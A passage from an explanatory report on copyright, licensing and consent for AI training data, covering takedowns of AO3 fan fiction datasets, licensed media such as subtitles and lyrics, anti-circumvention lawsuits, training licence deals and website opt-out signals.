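| Statement under penalty of perjury | The sender may act for the owner | The host removed the material because of a mistake or misidentification |
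| Identity | Signature and contact details | Signature, name, address and phone number |
| Agreement to a lawsuit | AO3 asks for consent to US jurisdiction | Consent to a US federal court, and to accept legal papers from the other side |
| What the host does | Removes the material and tells the uploader | Tells the first sender, then restores the material unless that person sues |

The sender of a notice must also believe in good faith that the law does not permit the use. In *Lenz v. Universal* (2015), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the sender must therefore consider fair use before sending the notice. A sender who knowingly makes a false claim can be liable for the harm it causes.

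According to Fanlore, notices had led to all of nyuuzyou's datasets being deleted or temporarily disabled by 23 April. The defender who objected that OTW did not own the stories also called the notices perjury. The sender of a notice swears to having the authority to send it, so OTW would have needed permission from at least some writers before sending one for them. OTW tells writers in its FAQ that it cannot contact other sites on their behalf.

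A notice from one writer can affect far more than one story. The writer's text was in a compressed file with thousands of others, and Hugging Face could not block a single entry without rebuilding the file, so disabling the whole dataset was much simpler.

Hugging Face usually sends uploaders a short message. In *Legal issue(s)*, staff member magdalnk tells the uploader of another dataset that the *New York Times* has sent a notice, and asks whether they plan to contest it. magdalnk writes that the company is "required" to remove access when it receives a notice. The law does not strictly require removal, but a host that ignores a valid notice loses its legal protection and risks liability if the material infringes. OTW, which runs a host itself, reserves the right to review each claim and decide whether the material infringes. *Takedown Policy (DMCA / TIDA)* (2026) records that OTW kept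 this position in its September wording.

nyuuzyou sent a counter-notice, but had heard nothing after a week. That was too soon to expect a result. Under US law, a host waits 10 to 14 business days after a counter-notice and then puts the material back unless the first sender has gone to court. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* gives the sender 14 US business days to take legal action under Hugging Face's rules, after which the company "may" restore the content.

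The AO3 dataset's page still shows Hugging Face's takedown message and a count of 2,244 downloads in the previous month. Fanlore does not report how the counter-notice ended. The counter-notice may have lacked legally required information, such as a real name and address, or Hugging Face may have chosen to keep the files offline, which the law allows. A host that refuses to restore material after a valid counter-notice loses only its protection against a claim from the uploader, and its terms of service may rule out most such claims.

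The procedure did not reach the copies on nyuuzyou's personal website, which was based in Russia. Some fans proposed reporting that site, and the Chinese site that briefly hosted the files, to the Russian and Chinese authorities for their LGBTQ and sexual content. That would have used censorship against the stories the fans were trying to protect.

Fan writers are more used to receiving takedown notices than sending them. *DMCA vs. Fair Use*, a law review post, cites a study in which about 30% of notices were potentially invalid. It adds that fans seldom file counter-notices because they lack money or legal knowledge. For the same reasons, few AO3 writers would be likely to sue a company that had trained on the files.

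### Copies without the stories

Another user, trentmkelly, later published *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset*, which covers about 13 million AO3 works without their text. It lists each story's number, title, username, labels and word count. Anyone who wants the text can use the number to find the page on AO3. trentmkelly says the list is for research and for training generative models, and refuses to answer copyright complaints about it.

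This position is fairly strong on copyright. Titles, dates and word counts are not protected, and a number in a list copies nothing from the story. trentmkelly also relies on the "server test", from a Ninth Circuit case in which a search engine did not infringe by displaying pictures stored on other people's servers. Some federal judges in New York have rejected the test, but it matters little here because the dataset displays no stories. The position is weakest on tags that writers make up themselves, since a few may be long and original enough to qualify for protection.

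A list of story numbers also lets writers control later access to their stories. If a writer deletes a story, the number no longer leads to it, and if the writer locks it, only people with an account can open it. At one story every five seconds, a single program would need about two years to fetch 13 million stories. Whoever collects the text still needs permission or a copyright exception, and a company that collects it for a commercial model breaks AO3's rules as OTW reads them.

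The list raises privacy issues as well as copyright ones, because it connects usernames to the ratings, relationships and content warnings of stories, including explicit ones. If someone can link a username to a real person, the entry is personal data under European privacy law, and the list's Creative Commons non-commercial licence does not change that.

### ao3.life

AO3 went offline on 29 October 2026 after a security incident and returned in a limited form on 15 November. Within hours of the outage, fans were sharing folders of stories they had downloaded, and copies of the archive appeared by the second day (Minkel, 2026, *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction's Deep Divisions*). One was ao3.life. Its creator, who used the name Ganesh, said AI agents running on 40 virtual machines had searched the internet for shared drives and earlier scrapes.

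Cole (2026) reported in *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It* that ao3.life offered the stories as e-books and as AI-generated audiobooks, which cost money after the first three minutes. The site promised writers 91% of the profits whenever they claimed them. An offer to pay later is not a licence, and AO3's position is that even a free audio recording needs the writer's permission.

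Ganesh took the site down on 2 November after receiving, by Ganesh's account, more than 2,000 removal requests in a single day. In that time the site had 126,592 visitors and sold about 11 audiobooks. Writers were supposed to prove they had written a story by leaving a note on their AO3 profile, which was impossible while AO3 was offline.

The protection for hosts would probably not have helped ao3.life, however quickly it handled removal requests, because the law protects sites that store what their users upload, and Ganesh's own software had collected the stories. A dataset builder who scrapes text is in the same position. Offering to remove anything on request may prevent complaints, but it is not a defence for the copying.

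The site also held stories that their authors had locked. One writer said on Bluesky that everything they had locked on AO3 was there. Locks stop scrapers without an account, but they cannot stop a reader from downloading a story and later putting it in a shared folder. Keaten (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Fans cheer as popular online platform for spinoff stories nears full return*, that writers were also angry about the shared folders. A dataset assembled from these folders would mix public, locked and deleted stories, with nothing in the text to tell them apart.

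### What fans object to

Many fans would object to training on their stories even if every court called it fair use, most commonly because they did not consent. In a post on the dataset's discussion page, quoted by Fanlore, the writer RaraeAves accuses scrapers of treating a story as something to collect and ignoring the person who wrote it and decided where it should go. On this view, posting a story for other fans to read does not give everyone who can download it permission to use it as raw material.

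For the same reason, OTW's support for an opt-out disappointed many fans. One commenter on its 2023 statement argued that an opt-out leaves the work to the writers, some of whom have died or have never heard of the dataset, and wanted companies to ask first.

Fan writers also use studios' work without asking permission. Allard School of Law describes a commenter who made this point and worried that stricter copyright enforcement could hurt fan works. Fans' own rules, however, separate borrowing from copying. On AO3, anyone may write a new story based on another fan's story without asking, but reposting, translating or recording it requires consent. By that rule, a dataset that reproduces whole stories needs consent. Training is harder to place, since learning general patterns resembles borrowing ideas, while memorising a story resembles reposting it.

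AO3 bans advertising and sales, and its writers publish for free. Some of them also resent the idea that a company could charge for a product built from their stories. This objection is more about fairness than law, although it overlaps with the ban on commercial scraping.

Fans also worry about what scraping does to the archive. Writers who locked their stories in 2025 made them harder for ordinary readers to find. During the 2026 outage, some writers said they would delete their work when the site returned. Minkel describes an older conflict behind this, in which new readers increasingly see stories as "content" and have little contact with the people who write them. If enough writers lock or delete their stories, scraping will have left readers and researchers with fewer public ones.

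Kalomaze, a Hugging Face user, argued that the protests hurt only small developers who publish their data, while large AI companies keep theirs secret. This is partly right, because writers can find and challenge only the datasets that are public. But large companies could also download the AO3 files, so publishing them did not help only small developers.

### The case for using fan fiction

Language models were probably trained on fan fiction long before 2025. OTW found AO3 pages in Common Crawl, a standard source of training data for language models. In 2023 fans noticed that a writing tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 reproduced the conventions of the "Omegaverse", a genre of erotic fan fiction with its own vocabulary. The tool's output alone would be weak evidence, since the vocabulary also appears in discussions and news articles about the genre.

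Betsy Rosenblatt, then the chair of OTW's legal committee, gave the best-known argument for training on fan works. In an interview in early 2023, quoted in Fanlore's *AO3 & AI Generated Content*, she said that machines trained on works such as fan fiction would learn "a much more contemporary, broad, inclusive, and diverse set of ideas" than they would from old public-domain books. The quotation caused an uproar when OTW repeated it that May. OTW apologised and said it was the opinion of one volunteer among more than 900.

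Rosenblatt's comparison with very old books is hard to dispute, but it is a weaker argument for taking fan fiction in particular, because other recent writing is available under open licences. A commenter on OTW's statement also doubted that more text would correct a model's biases. The commenter wrote that models trained on countless sentences about female firefighters still default to male firefighters, and that developers have to correct this directly.

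Researchers have more specific reasons for using fan fiction. Writers label their stories with ratings, warnings and relationships, which gives anyone building a content filter millions of examples already sorted. The same person may also write about several fictional worlds, so a researcher can test whether a program recognises a writer's style or only the subject. For this reason, PAN, a series of competitions in authorship analysis, used stories from FanFiction.Net in 2020.

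These studies rarely need a public copy of the stories. A university team can collect open works slowly, keep the text on its own computers, and publish the story numbers with its results. OTW has no policy against responsible academic collection, and researchers in the EU may be covered by the copyright exception for scientific research. A company that wants to train a commercial story generator has neither advantage. It would have to find writers who agree, check that their stories contain little from the original works, and accept that the owners of those works might still object.

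## Books, subtitles, lyrics and other licensed media

Publishers, studios and record companies sell access to their work, so a developer may already have paid for a copy of the material they want to train on, but the purchase gives them limited rights. Someone who buys a DVD owns the disc and may resell it, but the studio keeps the right to copy the film. Someone who buys an e-book often gets only a licence to read it. Amazon, for example, licenses Kindle books for the customer's personal, non-commercial use. A streaming subscription gives even less, because access ends when the customer stops paying.

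These purchases don't include permission to make the copies that training requires. A copyright exception may cover the copying, and the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* ruled that the company's scanning of print books it had bought was fair use. But a company that subscribes to a news archive whose terms forbid machine learning may face a claim for breach of contract. A notice printed in a book is weaker, because someone who buys the book in a shop has not agreed to it. Penguin Random House began adding a ban on AI training to its copyright pages in 2024. In the United States the notice gives the publisher few rights it did not already have, though it may help as an opt-out in the EU.

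### How to read a licence for training

A company buying a training licence should first check that the seller holds the rights, because older publishing contracts did not anticipate AI. In 2001 a federal judge in New York refused to stop Rosetta Books from selling e-books by authors who had given Random House the right to publish their novels "in book form", because the authors had probably kept the electronic rights. By the same reasoning, a publisher with a contract from 1985 may be unable to license training without the author's permission. Newspapers have a similar problem with old freelance articles. The US Supreme Court ruled in *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001) that buying an article for print did not entitle publishers to put it in an electronic database.

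The licence should identify each work, for instance by ISBN, because a translation, foreword or illustration may have a different owner from the main text. It should also name the acts it permits. A right to "use the content for research" leaves it unclear whether the company may train a commercial model, keep the cleaned text for the next model or let the model quote from the works.

When a three-year licence expires, the company can delete the text files, but it cannot easily remove what the model learned from them. The contract should therefore state whether the company may keep using the model and whether it may adapt the model further.

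A licence usually covers only the buyer. In the United States, the holder of a non-exclusive copyright licence generally cannot transfer it without the owner's consent. A university that licenses 10,000 e-books for training cannot post them as a dataset, and people who download its model receive no licence from the publishers. Whether they need one depends on whether the model's weights contain copies of the training text, which is disputed.

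### Subtitles

Volunteers share subtitle files on OpenSubtitles.org. They typically extract the text from DVDs, Blu-ray discs and streams with software that reads words from images, according to the journalist Alex Reisner, quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Popular A.I. Training Set Includes Data from OpenSubtitles*. OPUS, a project that collects translated texts for research, turns the files into a dataset. The dataset's 2024 release contains about 7.7 million files in 94 languages.

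The studio normally owns the copyright in subtitled dialogue. A translation has its own copyright, which the studio may also own if it paid for the translation. Fans who translate subtitles rarely have the studio's permission, and an Amsterdam court ruled in 2017 that they need it.

The studios did not supply the licence labels on these datasets. On its page for *OpenSubtitles*, OPUS disclaims ownership of the text and asks users to link to the subtitle website, as the corpus's compiler promised the site's operators. The operators could not license the dialogue either. On Hugging Face, Helsinki-NLP's *open_subtitles* had the licence tag "unknown", which is accurate. If an owner complains, OPUS removes the affected text from its next release, but copies of older releases still contain it.

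A later dataset can carry a clearer licence than its source without any new permission from rights holders. Creutz used the OPUS subtitle files to build Opusparcus, a collection of sentence pairs with similar meanings in six languages, and released it under a Creative Commons non-commercial licence. That licence can cover the ratings that students and staff at the University of Helsinki gave the pairs, but the dataset's documentation records no consent from the studios.

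Opusparcus is still less risky than the OpenSubtitles files it came from, each of which contains most of a film's dialogue in order. A pair such as "Am I beautiful?" and "Am I pretty?" is too short for copyright to protect, and because each pair appears without the lines around it, nobody could rebuild a film's dialogue from the dataset.

The Pile, a collection of about 825 GiB built by the research group EleutherAI to train language models, includes 446,612 OpenSubtitles documents and the subtitles of 173,651 YouTube videos. In *Datasheet for the Pile*, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) give the collection an MIT licence, but *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) reports finding no licence in the original paper or data release.

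Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) checked whether each source in *The Pile* was public, whether they had followed the host's terms, and whether the authors had consented. In their table, both subtitle collections pass only the first test. They also acknowledge that the subtitles' owners had not authorised OpenSubtitles to post them.

Gao and colleagues argued that including such sources did little further harm because the datasets were already widely available. That argument works poorly for the YouTube subtitles, which EleutherAI collected itself through an unofficial tool. Video creators normally own the words they write for their videos, and YouTube's automatic captions are mostly a copy of those words. Hypertext's *AI development needs to be paused until the theft problem is sorted* (2024) reports that Apple, Nvidia, Salesforce and Anthropic used the collection, which included subtitles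 from videos by the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee.

According to Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025), *The Atlantic* found more than 138,000 films and television episodes in the OpenSubtitles data, including documentaries by Ken Burns and Ava DuVernay.

Since December 2024, YouTube has let creators give outside companies permission to train on their videos. The option is off by default, so developers cannot treat an unchanged setting as consent.

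### Scripts, game text, lyrics and e-books

Studios usually own the screenplays of their films, and some post them online during awards season for voters to read. Researchers at Cornell University took 220,579 conversations from the scripts of 617 films to make the Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus. They ask users to cite their paper, but citing it does not provide the studios' permission. A studio's contracts with writers may also prevent it from licensing some scripts. In their 2023 agreement with the studios, Hollywood's screenwriters reserved the right to argue that using their scripts to train AI is prohibited.

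The text of a video game normally belongs to its publisher, and players' messages in the game's chat belong to the players unless they have agreed otherwise. Fans extract dialogue from the game's files or type it out while playing. Someone who writes a program to extract the dialogue can release the program under an MIT licence, but that licence does not cover the dialogue. The agreement players accept when they install a game may also forbid extracting its files.

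Songwriters or their music publishers own lyrics, while a record company usually owns the recording. Lyrics websites may have licences to display the words, but these don't normally let them authorise a dataset. Genius, a lyrics website, sued Google for copying lyrics in breach of its terms. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that copyright law displaced the contract claim, and Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics. A developer who copies lyrics from such a site may therefore run little legal risk from the site but still face a claim from the publishers. The risk of a publisher's claim is high because a song is short enough for a model to memorise whole. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over memorised lyrics.

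The musiXmatch dataset avoids much of this problem by giving only the number of times each common word appears in each of its 237,662 songs. Researchers can use these counts to study the subjects of songs, but a language model could not learn to write verses from them.

E-book datasets can contain books that their authors gave away as well as pirated ones such as those in Books3. BookCorpus2, another part of The Pile, has 17,868 books that their authors published themselves on the site Smashwords, though the datasheet describes these authors as "as of yet unpublished". In a 2021 study of an earlier version, Bandy and Vincent found hundreds of copies of a notice licensing a book for the reader's "personal enjoyment only". Offering these books free to readers did not by itself give permission to include them in a dataset under the MIT licence.

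### Getting past a digital lock

US law also forbids getting past some technical locks, whether or not the copying that follows infringes copyright. Section 1201 of the copyright statute bans getting around access controls, which limit who can open a work. For copy controls, which limit what people can do with a work, it bans supplying the tools to get around them but not the act itself. Statutory damages are $200 to $2,500 for each act, so a company that unlawfully unlocked a million videos could in theory owe at least $200 million. Fair use may not help, since a federal appeals court rejected that defence in a 2001 case about software for decrypting DVDs.

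The distinction is central to the record companies' case against Suno, the maker of a song generator. Suno told them it had downloaded recordings from YouTube with the tools YT-DL and YT-DLP. The record companies say that each YouTube video has a public page, but that YouTube scrambles the address of the media file with a regularly changing code called a rolling cipher, which Suno's tools got around. Suno replied that anyone can stream the songs for free, so the cipher only controls copying.

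*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026) let the claim go forward on 18 August. The judge compared it to an earlier case about VidAngel, which had decrypted film discs with software of its own choosing. Studios gave the keys only to makers of licensed players, so the right to watch a disc on such a player did not include a right to decrypt it some other way. The judge wrote that, under Suno's reasoning, disc encryption would stop being an access control if studios gave away a player with every disc.

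This reasoning has limits. A lock does not count as an access control if another way in is open. In a case about *World of Warcraft*, a court found that a system guarding the game's servers did not control access to the code and individual sounds, because buyers could reach these on their own computers. Using someone else's password, even without permission, is not circumvention, because the user goes through the lock instead of around it. Saylor left open whether Suno's tools bypassed the cipher or used a key that YouTube had issued.

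The same distinctions apply to subtitles. Someone who copies captions from the screen while a licensed player shows the film has probably not circumvented an access control, but someone who decrypts the disc with other software to extract the subtitle file probably has. A developer who later downloads the text from OPUS does not circumvent any access control, though the copy may still infringe copyright. The cipher in the Suno case protects the address of the audiovisual file, so anyone suing over YouTube captions alone would have to show that an access control protected the captions too.

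Most judges have so far let claims over YouTube downloads proceed. Hellerstein (2026) refused in April to dismiss Sony's claim against Udio, another song generator. Video creators' claims have also survived motions to dismiss against Snap and Apple, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) and *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026), and against ByteDance, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. A similar case against OpenAI has a hearing on 17 December 2026. The creators argue in their brief, Ted Entertainment (2026), that permission to stream a work does not include permission to obtain the underlying file.

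At this early stage, judges assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so none of these rulings establishes that a company broke the law. An appeal over Yout, a service for downloading YouTube videos, could settle more. Yout lost in a Connecticut court in 2022, and the appeal was still undecided in April, according to *Sustained YouTube scraping claim in US a boost for creators; questions remain* (Whitford, 2026). *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims* (Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues, 2026) adds that federal appeals courts disagree on whether an owner can sue over circumvention alone.

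Claims over web pages have had more mixed results. In December 2025 a New York judge ruled that ignoring robots.txt, a file listing what bots should not collect from a website, is not circumvention (Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, 2025). In July 2026 a California judge dismissed Google's claims against SerpApi, which sells data from Google's search results (PPC Land, *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, 2026). However, most of Reddit's circumvention claims against SerpApi have survived (Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC*, 2026).

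Critics think these claims go too far. McCarthy (2026) objects in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"* that courts are letting anti-circumvention law decide questions about public content that copyright law should decide. Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) reports GitHub's warning that a broad reading of section 1201 could threaten ad blockers, screen readers and web archives. These are good reasons for an appeals court to narrow the rule, but until one does, developers take a serious risk by downloading videos with tools such as YT-DLP.

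Until October 2027, an exemption lets researchers at non-profit US universities decrypt lawfully acquired films and e-books for text and data mining in scholarly research. The university must own its copies or have a licence with no end date, and it must keep the collection secure. The exemption applies only to section 1201 and gives no right to publish the text.

### What companies have paid for

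Companies that buy training rights seldom publish their contracts. The terms of the best-known deals come from announcements and press reports:

| Deal | What it covers | Announced or reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, November 2024 | Selected older books, if the authors agree | $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher; three years; limits on quoting the book in outputs |
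| *New York Times* and Amazon, May 2025 | News, recipes and sports coverage, for training and for excerpts in Amazon products | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Universal Music and Udio, October 2025 | Recordings and songs for a new service | Settles a lawsuit; songs made on the service stay there |
| Warner Music and Suno, November 2025 | Music for new, licensed models | Settles a lawsuit; artists choose whether to allow use of their voices and names; limits on downloads |
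| Disney and OpenAI, December 2025 | More than 200 characters in videos made with OpenAI's Sora | Three years; no actors' faces or voices; reportedly no training on Disney's works |

OpenAI's decision to close Sora in March 2026 ended the Disney deal long before its three years were up. The growth of the licensing market can weaken a fair use defence. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that a federal appeals court took this into account in September 2026.

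Few academic groups could afford these prices. At HarperCollins's rate, a three-year licence for as many books as Books3 contained would cost about $983 million, and Books3 made up only about an eighth of The Pile by size. Some university libraries' journal subscriptions include mining rights, but often only for non-commercial research by the university's own members.

A group that wants to release an open model would face obstacles beyond the price of licences. The deals with Udio and Suno depend on the company controlling what users do with the songs, and HarperCollins's limits on quoting depend on the developer being able to block long passages. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without those controls. An open-model builder would need a licence that expressly allows the release of weights and does not require the developer to police their use. The rights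 that Amazon or Microsoft has bought do not cover anyone else's model.

### A script is not a franchise

A licence to train on one script does not include general rights to its characters, which have separate copyright if they are distinctive enough. Warner Bros. bought film, radio and television rights to the novel *The Maltese Falcon* in 1930, but the novel's author, Dashiell Hammett, later let the broadcaster CBS use its detective, Sam Spade, in new radio stories. In 1954 a federal appeals court ruled that Warner's contract had not given it exclusive rights to the character.

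A developer has the opposite problem when they license a single film script and their model writes a new story about its hero. The script's owner may have authorised the training, but the character may belong to someone else or appear in other films. The developer would need the character's owner to allow those outputs, unless an exception covered them. The Disney deal allows outputs of this kind but reportedly rules out training.

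Characters can also enter the public domain in stages. In 2014 another appeals court ruled that anyone in the United States could use Sherlock Holmes as he appeared in the stories whose copyright had expired, although ten later stories were still protected. A developer who trains only on public-domain books can therefore use the characters as those books describe them, but traits that a later book or film added may still be protected.

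## Text collected from the web

Ordinary web pages supply most of the text in the largest training datasets, and few of their owners have licensed them for training. Developers often get this text from Common Crawl, whose free archive of copied web pages goes back to 2008. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) cites a lawsuit in which the *New York Times* put Common Crawl's share of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3 at 60%.

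### From a page to a model

A visitor to a public fan story posted on AO3 in 2019 could have looked for its terms in the author's note, hidden tags in the page's HTML, AO3's terms of service, and AO3's robots.txt file.

Common Crawl's bot, CCBot, follows a site's robots.txt rules. In a mailing-list thread, *Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?* (2022), a member of the team explained that the bot also follows only public links and samples each site without trying to copy all of it. Gizmodo's *Chatbots Have Stolen Fanfiction From a Gift Culture*, an opinion piece by a fan writer, estimates that most or all of the 32 billion words on AO3 in 2019 are in the crawl. This estimate is probably too high if CCBot only sampled the site.

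Corpus builders then filter the archive, usually by removing duplicates and keeping only the main text of each page. This discards the menus, footers and code, where a site is most likely to put a licence notice. A model developer mixes the resulting corpus with other sources, and the model's card may name the corpus but not the pages in it.

| Stage | Evidence of the story's terms that survives | What is missing |
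|---|---|---|
| Website | Author's note, tags, site terms, robots.txt | Nothing |
| Common Crawl archive | The page with its code, the date and often the site's robots.txt | The site's terms, unless CCBot copied that page too |
| Filtered corpus | The web address and date, if the builder kept them | Tags and footers, and perhaps the author's note |
| Model | Perhaps the name of the corpus | The list of pages |

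The web address and date are the most useful fields in a web corpus because a developer can use them to find the archived page and check its terms. FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages that Hugging Face made from Common Crawl, keeps both.

### What a licence on a crawl corpus covers

Several large web corpora, including FineWeb, Dolma and TxT360, carry the Open Data Commons Attribution licence (ODC-By), which requires little more than credit. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Common Pile v0.1* that this licence covers the collection but not the individual documents. Fan writers whose stories appear in FineWeb still own them, so a company that credits Hugging Face, FineWeb's publisher, meets the terms of the licence but does not have the writers' permission.

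According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, users generally cannot republish the crawled data unless fair use allows it. OpenWebSearch.eu's *Open Web Index Licence (OWIL)*, which covers a European web index, makes users responsible for getting any permission they need from the content's owners.

### The signals a site can give

Some signals cover whether a bot may fetch a page, and others cover what people may do with the text afterwards. The robots.txt file, which dates from 1994, is the first kind. Site owners can use it to tell GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, to stay out of a whole site or certain folders. They cannot use it to allow copying for search but not for training unless the crawler's operator runs a separate bot for each purpose.

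CCBot is a particular problem for site owners because researchers, archivists and AI developers all use what it collects. Blocking CCBot shuts out all of them, and an owner who allows the crawler cannot use an ordinary robots.txt rule to exclude the AI developers.

| Signal | What it can express | Who acts on it | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Any condition, in ordinary language | People who read them; few crawlers can | A contract with visitors who agreed to it |
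| robots.txt | Which bots may fetch which pages | Common Crawl and the declared bots of large AI companies | Not a licence or contract by itself; may count as an opt-out in the EU |
| "noai" tag in a page's code | No AI use of that page | Developers who choose to look for it | Largely untested |
| TDM Reservation Protocol (a file, a tag or a header sent with the page) | Whether the owner reserves text and data mining | Developers who choose to look for it | Designed as an opt-out of the EU kind |
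| Content Signals (a line in robots.txt) | Separate preferences on search, AI answers and AI training | Developers who choose to look for it | May count as an opt-out in the EU |

In the EU, courts and national laws differ on what form a valid opt-out must take. In the United States, owners keep their copyright whether or not they opt out. A site's terms of service probably do not bind a developer who gets the page from Common Crawl without visiting the site.

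Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied with it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research that found only moderate compliance among AI bots, partly because some identify themselves as other bots. If a site blocks GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks for them, the site's text can appear in a conversation even if both bots comply, and it may enter training if OpenAI trains on conversations.

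A robots.txt line that admits one bot is not a general permission. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers admitted OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others, because the papers had licensing agreements with OpenAI.

Newer standards are meant to let site owners express more. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, has a group called AIPREF working on a common vocabulary for preferences about AI use, and Common Crawl's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists Common Crawl among the participants. Really Simple Licensing, launched in 2025, lets site owners use robots.txt to point to licence terms, including a price. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes another protocol for consent and payment, on the grounds that site owners are using robots.txt as a licensing system when it can only state a preference. These standards help only if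 developers read the files and agree to pay, and for now developers can't infer what an owner wants from a missing file.

### Who sets the signal

Many site owners never choose their websites' consent signals. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3,445,751 working websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 and compared their files with web platforms' templates. Default settings accounted for 15% to 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country.

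The high figure comes from the Czech Republic, where many online shops use Shoptet, a platform whose preset options allow search and refuse AI training. In archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops, Lawenda found that the line refusing training appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026, which suggests that the platform added it for everyone at about the same time. On platforms that opt out by default, 60% to 95% of sites carry the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% where owners have to switch it on.

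It is legally unsettled whether an opt-out that a platform sets by default counts as the copyright owner's decision. A developer who ignores these opt-outs takes the risk that they do count, and cannot practically tell which site owners saw the setting and agreed with it. It is also easy to mistake permission to crawl for a licence. On a site such as AO3 or a public forum, the operator writes robots.txt but the users own the text, so the operator's permission to crawl is not a licence from the users.

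### How far restrictions have spread

The best-known measurement is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and others, 2024), which studied the websites behind three training corpora. According to the summary in *terms.txt*, the share of text in those corpora that robots.txt restricted for AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than 5% between April 2023 and April 2024. Among the most actively maintained sites, the share was more than a quarter. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, a corpus that Google filtered from Common Crawl, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

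Those figures describe the first year after companies began naming their AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites blocked GPTBot completely and 9.5% blocked CCBot. Among the top thousand, 25.2% blocked GPTBot. The figure was 34.2% for news outlets and 4.0% for shopping sites. About 4% of the million sites also blocked Google's ordinary search crawler, so some of this blocking is not aimed at AI. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) summarises another survey of popular sites, which found that rules about AI crawlers increased quickly at first and then more slowly.

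Lawenda's rates for October 2026 are much lower, from 0.70% of sites in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda counted every site on long national lists, and most of them were small, so the lower rates don't show that owners have changed their minds. Sites on a popularity ranking were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as the others. Refusals are therefore likely to be concentrated in the professionally run sites that supply a lot of well-edited text.

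The lists came from Common Crawl, which misses sites that block CCBot. To measure the effect, Lawenda also drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's official register. In this sample, 4.30% of the working sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the list missed about a third of the opt-outs. Estimates of opt-outs based only on a crawl will be too low for the same reason.

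In Lawenda's sample, no more than 0.092% of sites in any country explicitly opted out in their terms of service. The 45% figure for C4 measures restrictions by quantity of text, and large sites are more likely to have detailed terms, so the two figures are not comparable.

### Finding pages with an open licence

A dataset builder who wants web pages that permit reuse can search Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices. Most sites that use these licences link to the Creative Commons website or include a standard identifier in their code, so a program can find them. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) limits the search to Creative Commons because people describe other licences in too many different ways. Searching 52 crawls this way and filtering the results left about 260 million pages.

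Kandpal and colleagues searched the same number of crawls for pages marked CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0. They ranked the websites by quantity of text and checked the top 1,000 by hand, keeping a site only if the licence applied to all of its text. They kept 537, so nearly half of the sites failed the check even though each had a real Creative Commons notice somewhere.

A licence notice on a web page can be misleading, most commonly because it covers only part of the page. It may apply to one photograph, or a blog's home page may show several articles under different licences, as *Common Corpus* (2025) points out. Van Oort and colleagues give the example of a footer that licenses only the website's icons. A simple search for licence notices will also match pages that only discuss Creative Commons.

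To reduce these errors, van Oort and colleagues built a tool that reads the structure of each page and records where it found the licence notice. A licence tag in the page's header is stronger evidence than a link in the middle of an article. The tool also flags pages with conflicting licences. It collected about 149 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in eight languages from seven crawls, including 2.8 billion in Dutch.

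For its own Dutch model, one team kept only websites with a licence notice in the header or footer that allowed commercial use without share-alike terms. It then checked by hand every site with more than 250,000 words. This left about 40 million Dutch tokens, roughly 1.5% of the original Dutch text. The figure shows how little text remains when a builder insists on certainty about the licence, but it is not an error rate, because the team also dropped correctly labelled share-alike pages and sites that were too small to check.

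Automatic searches also miss openly licensed pages. Kandpal and colleagues found that many sites show their licence as an image of the Creative Commons badge, which a text search for "CC BY" does not detect. Other sites carry contradictory notices such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY". Kandpal and colleagues found no reliable way to automate these judgements and often had people review the pages.

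### Copied text under a valid-looking licence

A licence notice that covers a whole page can still be invalid if the site copied the text from elsewhere. Kandpal and colleagues collected about 330,000 wikis whose records showed an open licence, then removed those that appeared to consist largely of copied material, such as song lyrics or transcripts. On YouTube, where they found that false licences were widespread, they hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that published their own work.

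Removing duplicates does little to catch pages that put an open licence on someone else's work. Kandpal and colleagues dropped repeated web addresses, then used a compact record of word sequences to drop any page that shared 80% of its sequences with earlier text. This removes extra copies only within the open collection. If a blog copies a newspaper article and adds a CC BY notice, the blog's copy looks unique because the newspaper's own page has no such notice and the search never selected it.

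To catch copied text on openly licensed pages, a builder would have to compare those pages with the rest of the crawl and look for earlier copies on sites without a licence. An earlier copy is a good reason to drop the page or ask about it, though it doesn't prove infringement, since the same person may have posted the text twice. The check misses text copied from a printed book.

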